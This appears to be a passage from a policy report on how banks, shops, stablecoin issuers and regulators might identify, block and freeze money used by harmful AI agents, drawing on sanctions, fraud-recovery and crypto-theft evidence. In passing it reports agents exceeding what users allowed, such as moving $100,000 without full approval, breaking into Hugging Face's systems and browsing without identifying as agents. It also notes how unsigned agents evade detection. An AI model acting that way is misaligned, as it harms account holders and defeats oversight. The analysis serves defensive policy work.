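Both schemes rely on some kind of register, and a register's reliability depends on how well each entry is checked. "Know your agent" services do this checking. They typically verify the operator as a bank would verify a business customer, record what the agent may do, and issue a credential that other parties can check. Otsuka and colleagues found that the products on sale use incompatible formats and rely on different authorities, so a shop might have to consult several registers and could still miss the right one. Reid and colleagues also count agent identity standards, which other controls depend on, among the current gaps.

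The identity company Proof's x401 protocol lets a website require, before approving a transaction, that an agent show a link to a person verified by a government ID and a biometric signature (Daodu, 2026, *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*). A gang could pay a stranger to pass that check, but the police would still have that person to question.

### A missing signature proves nothing

A request without a signature may come from a person, an agent whose maker never registered it, or a registered agent whose software left the signature off.

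Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Amazon blocked it two weeks later, complaining that Muse does not identify itself as an agent when it browses. Meta replied that Muse has no access to passwords or payment methods and that the user approves every transaction. But as Daodu points out, those safeguards operate inside Muse, where Amazon cannot check them.

Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visits, 800 from people and 200 from agents, and 150 of the agents sign their requests. The shop can easily recognise those 150, but the other 50 are as hard to tell from the 800 people as before. A fraudster's agent will be among the 50, since its operator has no reason to sign. Signatures therefore help the shop let well-behaved agents through and trace one that malfunctions, but they do little to help it find an agent that somebody wants to hide.

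To rule out an agent, the shop would have to test whether the visitor is a person. A puzzle is weak evidence, because agents can solve many puzzles or pay someone to do so. A fingerprint or face check at login is stronger evidence, but the person could then hand the browser to an agent. A check at every payment closes most of that gap, but burdens all 800 people.

### Banks that refuse every outside agent

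Large US banks have responded by refusing outside agents altogether. Axios reported on 22 October 2026 that banks were detecting AI agents inside customer accounts, and Reuters confirmed that major banks were blocking them (Gulf News, *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*). The banks dealing with the issue include JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley. Some agents had logged in with customers' own passwords, while others had contacted call centres or tried things that customers had apparently not asked for.

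Reports differ on how well banks can spot agents. A banking-industry source told Reuters that banks typically detect and block transactions by agents using customers' logins, according to Gulf News. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* reports that banks are finding it harder to tell agents from people because the agents use those logins. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, said the firm blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. He thinks the number is small because people don't yet use agents for their finances. But Muse alone had 2.5 million US downloads in its first twelve days, according to Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), so Schwab could also be missing many. The count of blocked attempts can't settle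 this because it leaves out the agents that got through.

There is also little evidence of harm. The law firm Jones Walker passes on an example of an agent that reset a customer's password, changed which accounts could approve transfers and moved $100,000 without the customer's full approval, but it names neither the bank nor the agent. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the activity that Reuters and Axios described, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

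Banks also have a commercial reason to refuse agents. They depend on cheap deposits, and an agent could move a customer's idle cash to whichever bank pays the most interest, as Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* notes. The blocking is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Still, when an institution can't establish the second link, it either refuses agents as a class or leaves the cost of mistakes with the customer. Wells Fargo and Citi have told customers that anyone who lets an agent use their accounts accepts responsibility for its errors, according to Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026).

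Schwab is developing a connection that would let agents read balances but not move money. Blaze Media quotes the investor David Sacks praising an American Express connection in Muse that lets users grant, limit and revoke access. With such a connection, the institution knows that the agent, not the customer, is using it, and can withdraw the agent's access without cutting off the customer's own access.

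### What Arizona has not disclosed

Kris Mayes, Arizona's attorney general, has disclosed little about the criminal investigation into rogue agents in banks that she announced in November 2026. She declined to identify the companies involved other than OpenAI. She said her office had been in contact with Arizona banks but would not name them or describe their responses, according to NDTV. She did not say how the agents got in.

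Attribution depends most on how the agents got in. If they broke into the banks' systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, investigators have to trace them to an operator who may not know about the break-in. If customers shared their passwords, investigators can trace the agents through the account holder, but the banking-industry source told Reuters that such access cannot automatically be called unauthorised. Sacks says most of the activity Axios described appears to be this kind of access. Several banks and other parts of US infrastructure had large outages in the weeks before the announcement, but according to RYT9's *รัฐแอริโซนาเปิดสอบสวนทางอาญา OpenAI ปมเอเจนต์ AI แทรกซึมระบบธนาคาร* (2026), nobody had disclosed that agents caused them.

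### Who acts when an agent shops on Amazon?

The fullest legal argument so far about who is behind an agent's action comes from Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity responded with an accusation similar to the suspicion about banks and deposits. It said Amazon wanted to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

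On 9 March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site while the case continued. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It held that when a user gives the agent a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

The court relied on how Comet works, which Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The agent sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and noted that Amazon's reading of the law could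 expose ordinary users to prosecution.

In September the appeals court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon amended its suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, narrowed the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

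For now, this law treats the customer as the one who acts, at least with an agent built like Comet. Amazon can still refuse such agents by technical means or under its terms of use, as it did with Muse. But the ruling makes it harder to stop a million agents at once by going to one company. If Amazon has to act against customers one by one, it cuts off the person along with the agent. The Ninth Circuit limited its holding to the record before it, and the answer could differ for an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts Amazon from there.

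### Most alarms will be false

Banks that can't identify agents directly have to infer their presence, and the harm, from behaviour. The earlier screening example, with one harmful agent in 100,000, showed that most cut-offs would then be mistakes. The same rates can be applied to a bank's accounts. With p for the share of harmful accounts (0.001 per cent), s for the share of them that the detector catches (99 per cent) and f for the false-alarm rate (0.1 per cent), the number of wrongful suspensions for each right one is

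f × (1 − p) / (s × p) = (0.001 × 0.99999) / (0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 101

The rates are invented, and real ones may be much better or worse, but the formula shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change, per million accounts | Right suspensions | Wrongful suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Detector catches 99.9% of harmful accounts | 10 | 1,000 |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 |
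| Bank screens only 10,000 accounts that it knows agents use, and all the harmful ones are among them | 9.9 | 10 |
| Bank suspends only if an equally accurate, independent second check agrees | 9.8 | 1 |

Catching more of the harmful accounts barely changes the result. Knowing which accounts agents use changes it a great deal, which is a good argument for the identification schemes, but the condition in that row is hard to meet. If a gang's agent logs in with a person's password, its account is among the other 990,000, which nobody is screening. The last row also overstates the improvement if both checks look for unusual spending, because a customer who is moving house and buying furniture at midnight will fail both.

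False alarms also slow the search for the right account. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each of the 1,010 alarms, checking them all would take 168 hours. Five reviewers would need about 34 hours, and a harmful account in the middle of the queue would wait about 17. A bank can avoid some of this delay by holding one payment and asking the customer to confirm it, which takes an innocent person a minute. It could then fully suspend only the accounts where the customer denies the payment or doesn't answer.

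### Timing the links in drills

The 120 minutes in the card-fraud example are invented, and measured times would be far more useful. Banks, shops and agent services could get them by running drills. An organiser would start an agent that places test orders or moves test money, without telling the staff on duty when, and would time how long they took to establish each link. Some drills should take place at three in the morning. Some agents should have their own identity, others should use a shared key or a customer's login, and a few should belong to an operator who has been told not to help.

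Timing each link separately would show where to spend money. If a bank takes two minutes to find the card, an hour to find the instance and two days to find a person who answers, its rules should let it suspend a card before it has found anyone to ask. If finding the instance takes an hour with a shared key and one minute with separate keys, the housing association has a reason to issue twelve separate keys.

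Even if staff identify the right agent within an hour in all of 20 drills, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. About 60 successes in a row would lower that limit to 5 per cent. The organiser should also include innocent customers who behave oddly in the drills and count how many of them the staff suspend, because a bank could otherwise get a fast time by suspending everybody.

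## How fast are bank accounts frozen, and how much money escapes?

A bank that knows which account an agent is using still has to freeze the account before the agent moves the money. For decades, governments have used sanctions to order banks to freeze the property of named people and firms, so sanctions provide the longest record of how such orders work.

### From a name on a list to a blocked account

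A sanctions freeze begins when a government or the UN Security Council designates a person or firm as meeting the criteria of a sanctions programme, often after officials have spent weeks or months compiling a file. The government or council then publishes the name on a list, with details such as aliases, a date of birth or a passport number. Banks load the entry into their screening software, which compares it with the names of their customers and the names on payments. When the software finds a likely match, an employee checks whether the customer is the listed person or firm. If so, the bank blocks the account and reports what it holds to the authorities. US banks must report within ten business days.

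The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to freeze the property of people on UN terrorism lists "without delay", defined in its glossary as ideally within hours of the designation. The freeze must also come without warning, so that the person can't empty the account first. In the 2010s FATF's evaluators criticised several EU countries for being too slow. A UN listing bound their banks only after the EU had copied it into its own law, which could take days or weeks.

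Even a country that meets the standard may be slow to stop someone, because the time limit runs only from designation. By then officials have already detected the target, identified it and decided to act, so "without delay" covers only the propagation part of the cut-off delay. If officials take 60 days to prepare a case and banks take six hours to block the account, the standard applies to 0.4 per cent of the total time.

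A listed person may also hold money through companies that are not on any list. The US Treasury's sanctions office therefore treats a company as blocked if listed persons together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or through other companies. If two listed brothers own 30 and 25 per cent of a haulage firm, banks must freeze the firm's account even though the firm itself isn't listed. If they own 30 and 19 per cent, the rule doesn't apply, even if the brothers make every decision. An EU freeze also covers property that the target controls but doesn't own, as Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024) explain in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*.

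An agent fits neither test well. It has no passport number for the software to match, and in law it owns nothing, so the account it uses belongs to its operator or to someone whose login it has taken. A government could reach the accounts the fraud gang's agent uses by listing the gang. It could also list the dissolved company behind the trading agent, but if the agent had since opened an account elsewhere under another name, the listing wouldn't lead a bank to that account.

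### Euro payments by Russian banks

Drott and colleagues measured how much money still moved after the EU sanctioned Russian banks in 2014 and 2022. They used daily records from TARGET2, the system banks used to settle euro payments with one another until March 2023. They compared sanctioned Russian banks with unsanctioned ones to separate the effect of sanctions from shocks that affected both groups, such as changes in the Russian economy.

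After the 2014 sanctions, payments into the accounts of sanctioned banks fell by 59 per cent and payments out by 50 per cent. After the stricter measures of 2022, both fell by about 92 per cent. Each type of measure has a coefficient β in the statistical model, and e^β is the share of payments that remained. For money coming into a frozen bank's accounts, β was −4.864, so the share was e^−4.864 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. That share is the leakage, L, in the formula for total harm, at least for this one payment system.

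| EU measure in 2022 | Incoming payments that remained | Outgoing payments that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on raising money in EU capital markets | 12% | 10% |
| Freeze | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Exclusion from SWIFT, the messaging service | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The first row is the least reliable. When Drott and colleagues followed each pair of banks separately, the capital-market ban had no clear effect, and neither did the 2022 measures taken together. The freeze and the exclusion from SWIFT still had clear effects in that test, with leakage of about 2 per cent at most. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the true leakage for incoming payments after a freeze could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.5 per cent.

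These figures come close to Denton's strong claim that exclusion stops the target, but only for euros in one system. A sanctioned bank could still use other currencies or a system such as China's CIPS, and Drott and colleagues cannot rule this out. They also found that payments by banks in China, Turkey and the Baltic states rose relative to those of Russian banks. Some of that relative increase may be rerouted trade, although their data cannot show this.

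Leakage was also low largely because the targets were easy to recognise. Every payment in TARGET2 carries a code that identifies the banks at either end, so a correspondent bank, which handles payments for a foreign bank, can refuse a sanctioned bank without investigating. A payment by the bakery's agent carries no such code for the agent.

### Money that moves first, or moves elsewhere

A target that learns of a freeze in advance has time to move its money. The EU decided on 1 March 2022 to exclude seven Russian banks from SWIFT, and the exclusion took effect on 14 March. The EU froze four of those banks, including VTB, one of Russia's largest, only on 8 April, 38 days after the decision. Incoming and outgoing payments both fell by about 99 per cent before the exclusion took effect, so the banks do not appear to have used the 13 days before it to get money out. European banks and their customers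 probably stopped dealing with the seven early, to avoid payments getting stuck halfway.

Drott and colleagues cite a 2017 study of German financial flows by Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch, which also found a drop before sanctions began. Neither result rules out that some targets move money before a freeze. Two of the seven banks, VEB and VTB, had been under EU sanctions since 2014 and could have moved assets years earlier, and a person who fears being sanctioned can move assets without leaving a trace in payments between banks.

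Money can also reach the same place through a different office of the same bank. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and colleagues, 2023) studied German banks' lending in countries under financial sanctions, using data that the banks had to report to their regulators. An earlier version of the paper covers eleven sanctions episodes between 2002 and 2015 and compares lending to affected countries with lending elsewhere, before and after each measure. It found that banks in Germany cut their positions in the affected countries by 38 per cent. The published figure is about 37 per cent.

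In the published version, their foreign branches and subsidiaries increased lending instead, in some cases because the country where they operated had imposed no sanctions. Affiliates in countries that had imposed the same sanctions as Germany also lent more if those countries had weak institutions and anti-crime policies. This isn't a direct measure of evasion, since most borrowers in a sanctioned country are not on any list and lending to them can be legal. But it suggests that a payment company that closes a harmful agent's account should check whether its foreign subsidiaries will open another.

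### Calling back a payment

Sanctions stop a known target's future payments, while the FBI has a narrower and faster tool for a payment that has already gone to a fraudster. In 2018 it set up a Recovery Asset Team, which follows a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The victim asks the sending bank to recall the money and files a complaint online. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Nobody has to identify the fraudster first, because the victim's transfer shows where the money went.

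The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers the latest full year. The team handles transfers within the United States itself and works with the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN, and foreign police on transfers abroad. Subtracting the domestic losses from the total gives the amount for transfers abroad:

| Transfers in 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
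| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833m | $507m | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331m | $172m | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164m | $679m | 58% |

So even when police and banks worked together on a known account, 42 per cent of the money escaped. The team also handled only 3,900 incidents, or 0.4 per cent of the million complaints the FBI's centre received. It helped to freeze $679 million, about 3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, more than half of which involved cryptocurrency. Frozen money can be returned only after the bank and the authorities establish whose it is.

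Freezing one account can protect later victims. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving false instructions for a house purchase. The team had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a victim, and that the fraudsters had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the fraud and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the wire.

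Banks need to freeze accounts quickly because fraudsters try to move the money out. FinCEN advised banks in 2016 that it recovers money more successfully when it hears of a fraudulent transfer within 24 hours. The chances of recovery fall faster when money leaves the receiving account faster. If half of the remaining money leaves every 12 hours, a bank that freezes the account after six hours saves 71 per cent, and one that takes a day saves 25 per cent. If half leaves every ten minutes, a freeze after an hour saves under 2 per cent. Both rates are hypothetical, but the faster one is possible with instant payments, which arrive within seconds at any time of day and which the sender normally can't cancel.

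The team can follow the money through a "second hop" to another bank if it learns of the onward transfer. With instant payments, the money may make several hops before the victim notices the first. Banks can delay payments that look suspicious, for instance by holding the first large transfer to a new recipient overnight, but this also delays many honest payments.

The FBI also reports thefts in which a criminal takes over an account and sends 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at different banks. If one employee contacts 50 banks in turn and spends ten minutes on each request to freeze the money, the last bank learns of the theft after 8 hours 20 minutes. An agent can send 50 transfers as easily as one, so a team trying to stop agents will need an automatic way to alert all the receiving banks at once.

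### Three banks behind most of the spam

The studies above concern one-off thefts and state-imposed sanctions. Evidence on businesses that adapt to keep trading comes from the spam email that advertised pills, imitation watches and pirated software around 2010.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam trade that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and grouped them by the sales programme that ran each shop and paid spammers a commission for each customer. They then tried to place 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 were authorised. Because they worked with the cards' issuer, they could see which bank had collected each payment for the seller.

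Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them handled over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods. The other things a spammer needed were easier to come by:

| What a spammer needs | How concentrated it was in 2010 | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | The largest host had just over 10% of the web servers | Available on demand, from about $30 a month |
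| Bank account for card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | At least five days and often weeks, plus fees |

The 95 per cent figure assumes that all sites in a programme use the same bank, which was true in all but two of the cases that could be checked. In further orders placed over the following four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that banks issuing cards to Americans could refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. Investigators would keep the blacklist current by making test purchases, which take less time than a seller needs to get a new bank account. The researchers had not tested this idea. Virus Bulletin, a trade publication, warned in *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) that closing the banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before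 and much spam sells nothing directly.

### When the card networks acted

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods and raised its fines. Card networks and well-known brands also agreed on a faster complaint process. A brand owner buys a counterfeit from a site and sends the evidence to the card network, which identifies the seller's bank and tells it to deal with the account or face fines.

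McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (*Priceless*, 2012) followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and identified 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programmes, which let them compare what sellers did before and after a complaint.

The results were strongest for pirated software. In late November 2011 one large software maker began a sustained campaign of complaints. The programmes, which had relied on four banks, spread to eleven new ones, and three of the original four disappeared from the data. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the campaign decimated card sales of counterfeit software. Complaints against pharmacies were less carefully organised and did less damage, but some programmes closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment,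 and fewer orders went through.

Some of the decline in software sales may have had other causes. One of the Latvian banks that disappeared had collapsed in a banking crisis at about the same time. Some sellers had also learned to recognise test buyers and refuse their orders, so a refused order did not always mean the seller had lost its bank. The test orders covered only Visa, and few were placed between April and August 2011.

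Sellers also adapted in other ways. In February 2011, six large pharmacy programmes switched at about the same time from one bank in Azerbaijan to another in the same city, which suggests that one payment company was arranging accounts for all of them. The 33Drugs programme kept accounts at several banks at once, which brought its replacement time, R, close to zero.

If a seller has no spare accounts, the share of time it can trade depends on how persistently the complainant reports each new account. If a new account takes 14 days to open (R) and a complaint closes each one after 7 days (D), the seller can trade for D / (D + R) = 7 / (7 + 14), or a third of the time. If complaints take 90 days to work, it can trade for 87 per cent of the time.

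Losing an account was more expensive for sellers when the bank was withholding some of their money. Banks commonly held back 10 per cent of a high-risk seller's income for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, so a seller taking $1 million a month could have up to $600,000 at risk when its bank closed the account. This replacement cost, c, grows with the size of the business and is much harder to absorb than the price of a one-dollar domain name.

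### Which lessons apply to agents

The spam studies support Denton's weak claim and, for card sales of pirated software, something close to his strong one. They apply best to an agent that has to be paid repeatedly, like the one the fraud gang uses to send false invoices. Each victim's payment shows where the gang banks, much as a test purchase did, and a few banks and card networks can refuse later payments. A bank could also hold back part of the income of a new business that collects money through an agent.

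These findings apply less well to an agent that mainly spends money. A seller sees which bank a payment comes from but has no reason to make a test purchase from the buyer, and an agent that needs only one payment for a harmful act makes no later payments that could be blocked. The findings provide no evidence about agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, which paid nobody.

Two conditions that helped in these cases will often be missing with AI agents. The first is an identified target. Sanctions need a published name, and the FBI needs an account number that a victim has reported, but a bank that suspects an agent may have neither. The second is enough time for people to decide. A software company could take weeks over a complaint and still hurt a seller who planned to trade for years, whereas an agent with access to instant payments may finish in minutes. Canadian banks took two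 days to begin freezing protesters' accounts in 2022, which was quick for people working from a new order.

Agents may or may not depend on as few intermediaries as the spam sellers. Agents that pay by card depend on the same two networks. If they pay in stablecoins, the issuers may be able to freeze the coins, but issuers are a different chokepoint with their own record of delays.

### A fire drill for freezing accounts

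A drill with banks could replace some of these guesses with measurements. It would start where the earlier drills for identifying agents stop, once staff have found the right account. A central bank would publish a fictitious name or account number on a test list. Participating banks would already hold matching accounts, and a program would try to send a small payment from each one every minute. The time from publication to the last successful payment would be the propagation time, and the total paid after publication would be the money that escaped.

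The organiser should run the drill at noon on a weekday and again on a Sunday night, and test cards, ordinary transfers and instant payments separately. Some accounts should belong to a company that listed persons own through another company, to measure how long banks take to apply the 50 per cent rule. Some test accounts should be at banks' foreign subsidiaries, since the German evidence suggests that these might not act. Each bank should also hold a few innocent accounts under names similar to the listed ones, so that the organiser can count how many it freezes by mistake.

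The FBI could contribute without running a drill by sorting its 3,900 cases according to the hours between the transfer and the request to the receiving bank. Ten groups of 390 cases would be enough to estimate the share of successful freezes in each group to within about five percentage points. People who report late may differ from those who report early in other ways, such as the type of fraud, so the comparison would be fairest within one type of fraud and one payment method.

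## Can crypto-assets held by an agent be frozen?

An agent can keep crypto-assets in three ways, and for each of them the answer depends on who can stop the coins from moving.

If the agent has an account at an exchange, the exchange holds the private keys and can refuse a withdrawal. It also normally knows its customer's name. If the agent holds its own keys, in what regulators call an unhosted wallet, it can make transfers without going through a firm. The issuers of most stablecoins can still freeze them there by blocking the wallet's address. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could do this, and neither do a few stablecoins. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) mentions one of these, DAI, as a coin without a freeze function that sanctioned Iranians might turn to.

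| What the agent holds | Who can block it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Coins in an exchange account | The exchange | The account, or the customer's name |
| Stablecoins with an issuer, in the agent's own wallet | The issuer | The address |
| Bitcoin, ether or DAI in the agent's own wallet | Normally nobody, until the agent deals with a firm that can refuse | Nothing helps |

The middle row covers a lot of money. According to FATF, about 90 per cent of stablecoins had a central issuer in mid-2025. Chainalysis, which sells tracing software, estimates that stablecoins made up 84 per cent of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions that year, but it can count only the addresses it has already linked to crime.

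### How an issuer blocks an address

A stablecoin is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, which keeps a list of addresses and the balance of each. The issuer can write a second list into it, of addresses that may not move their coins. A freeze then goes through these steps:

1. Police, a victim or the issuer's own monitoring staff identify an address.
2. The issuer checks the request and decides whether to act.
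3. Authorised employees sign an instruction to add the address to the blocked list.
4. Once the blockchain has recorded the instruction, the contract rejects any transfer from that address.
5. Later the issuer can unblock the address, or destroy the coins in it and issue new ones to their owner.

The issuer doesn't need to know who holds the coins, so a freeze works the same way whether the address belongs to a person or an agent. This lets the issuer skip most of the attribution that would otherwise add to the cut-off delay.

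Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, requires more than one signature for the third step. This prevents a single dishonest or hacked employee from freezing a customer's money, but it leaves a gap between the first signature and the last. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* describes one gap of 44 minutes and estimates that holders moved over $78 million during such gaps. Newsio's *Tether blacklist delay allowed $78M in illicit USDT transfers* (2025), which reproduces a Cointelegraph article, reports that the estimate covers November 2017 to May 2025 and includes $28.5 million on the Ethereum blockchain and $49.6 million on Tron. On Tron, 170 of 3,480 blocked wallets (4.9 per cent) moved money before the freeze took effect.

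AMLBot sells compliance services and helps clients get stolen coins frozen, so it has an interest in the subject. Tether replied that the sum should be compared with the more than $2.7 billion it had blocked, which would mean the gap let through about 3 per cent. Neither figure includes coins that left before anyone at Tether signed anything, and that loss is probably larger. Coin Insider's *Tron, Tether and Chainalysis Launch Task Force to Freeze Stolen USDT Faster* (2026) cites freezes within 24 hours of a police request as an achievement of an earlier partnership between Tether, Tron and the tracing company TRM Labs. Bloomberg reported that the partnership closed in August 2026 amid slow responses and poor coordination. Its successor, launched on 12 November, has announced no target for how quickly coins should be frozen after detection.

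### How much the issuers have frozen

Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total, each worth about a dollar (The Paypers, *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, 2026). In April 2026 it reported $4.4 billion. Both figures are Tether's own, and it published the later one while disputing a US Senate staff report that called USDT a financial lifeline for Iran.

Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, USDC, has historically frozen far less. AMLBot's analysts counted about $109 million frozen between 2023 and 2025. In October 2026, Circle froze $823 million in a single evening after the theft from the exchange Binance.

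Denton values cut-offs partly because someone can undo them, but issuers seldom undo a freeze. BitOK, another analysis company, examined two years of USDT freezes on Ethereum and Tron. According to COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti*, Tether released 19 per cent of the money it froze on Ethereum in the first year and 1.2 per cent of what it froze in the second. The law firm EMM Legal, which takes on such cases, states in *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* that only 3.6 per cent of blocked addresses have ever been unblocked. Low release rates would be good news if every frozen address belonged to a thief, but they could also mean that innocent holders give up. An owner may need police reports and court orders from several countries, and Tether's lawyers have discussed fees of up to 20 per cent for reissuing coins. Tether says it has reissued about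 $1.28 billion to victims and police.

People can also lose money by paying a blocked address. BitOK found that 463 blocked wallets had received $65.7 million after being frozen, and Tether later destroyed those coins. A purchasing agent that doesn't check the blocklist before paying a supplier could repeat this mistake many times in an hour.

### Bybit, February 2025

On 21 February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the theft looked like a routine transfer and the staff approved it. Nearly everything they took was ether or tokens that represent ether, and they exchanged the tokens for ordinary ether within hours.

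Most of the figures for what happened next come from Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, who wanted to reassure customers and recruit bounty hunters. The rest come from TRM Labs, which sells tracing software to police forces and exchanges.

| Date | What had happened to the money | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | At least $160m had gone through laundering services (TRM Labs) | About $43m (Bybit) |
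| 26 February | Over $400m had gone through them (TRM Labs) | |
| 4 March | The thieves had turned 83% into bitcoin, and investigators had lost track of 20% (Zhou) | 3% |
| 21 April | Investigators had lost track of 28% (Zhou) | 3.8% |

Between the theft and 4 March the thieves converted about $106 million a day, so a freeze that took a day to arrange would have missed about that much. According to FATF, they spread the money over more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets, so each address that investigators identified held only a small part of it.

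Tether blocked only about $181,000, mainly because the thieves held hardly any USDT rather than because of how fast it acted. One project that issued some of the ether tokens did much better, recovering 15,000 stolen tokens during the eight hours its withdrawals took to complete. That delay was in place before the theft and applied to every customer, so nobody had to detect a thief first.

The thieves did depend on a hub, THORChain, a network that exchanges coins between blockchains. Zhou reported that 72 per cent of the stolen ether passed through it. Some of its operators voted to halt trading in ether, but others reversed the decision. THORChain was a chokepoint of the sort Farrell and Newman describe, but no government could give it orders.

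### Binance, October 2026

The same group stole more than four times as much from Binance, the world's largest exchange, on 29 October 2026. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026), drawing on TRM Labs, reports that the thieves emptied wallets on ten blockchains, with most of the theft taking about 20 minutes. Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle followed three minutes later. The thieves kept ether and bitcoin worth about $2.4 billion.

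Tether claims to have frozen more money in less time, over $1.5 billion within 30 minutes. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, notes that the thieves did not own all of the wallets the issuers blocked. This may explain part of the difference, and it means that some other holders lost the use of their coins.

The issuers acted on the addresses alone. Two days later, the FBI blamed North Korea and asked exchanges and other services to block a list of addresses, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (2026). President Trump questioned the attribution the same day. If Tether had waited for certainty about the culprit, the thieves could have exchanged the coins for ether, as the FBI saw them doing with the rest. The response also affected Binance's customers, because the exchange suspended all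 withdrawals on Thursday and only began to restore them on Sunday morning, according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026).

### When a blockchain's own operators step in

The last row of the first table reads "normally nobody" because the operators of a blockchain can sometimes act together to block a holder's transactions. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as code on the Sui blockchain. Computers called validators check every Sui transaction, and approval requires validators that hold more than two thirds of the coins pledged to secure the network. Validators with just over a third of those coins can therefore block an address by ignoring its transactions. Enough of them did so the same day to freeze about $162 million. The attacker had already moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum, where the Sui validators had no power.

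A week later, validators holding about 90 per cent of the votes approved a change that moved the frozen money to a recovery account without the attacker's signature. The attacker's private key protected the coins only while the validators required its signature. Bitcoin and Ethereum have many more independent operators, and Ethereum's have not reversed a theft since 2016, so an agent that holds ether faces much less of this risk.

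| Theft | Stolen | Blocked | Time taken | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | $1.46bn | about $54m | Two months | 4% |
| Cetus | $223m | $162m | Same day | 73% |
| Binance, TRM Labs' count | $6.36bn | $1.8bn | 40 minutes | 28% |
| Binance, with Tether's own figure | $6.36bn | $2.3bn | Hours | 36% |

The kind of asset explains these shares better than response speed does. The Binance freeze was the fastest but still missed about two thirds of the money.

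### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum. Users pay fixed amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to a new address, using a mathematical proof that shows they made one of the deposits but not which one. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change or switch off the main contracts. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash, including those contracts, on its sanctions list, alleging that criminals had laundered over $7 billion through it.

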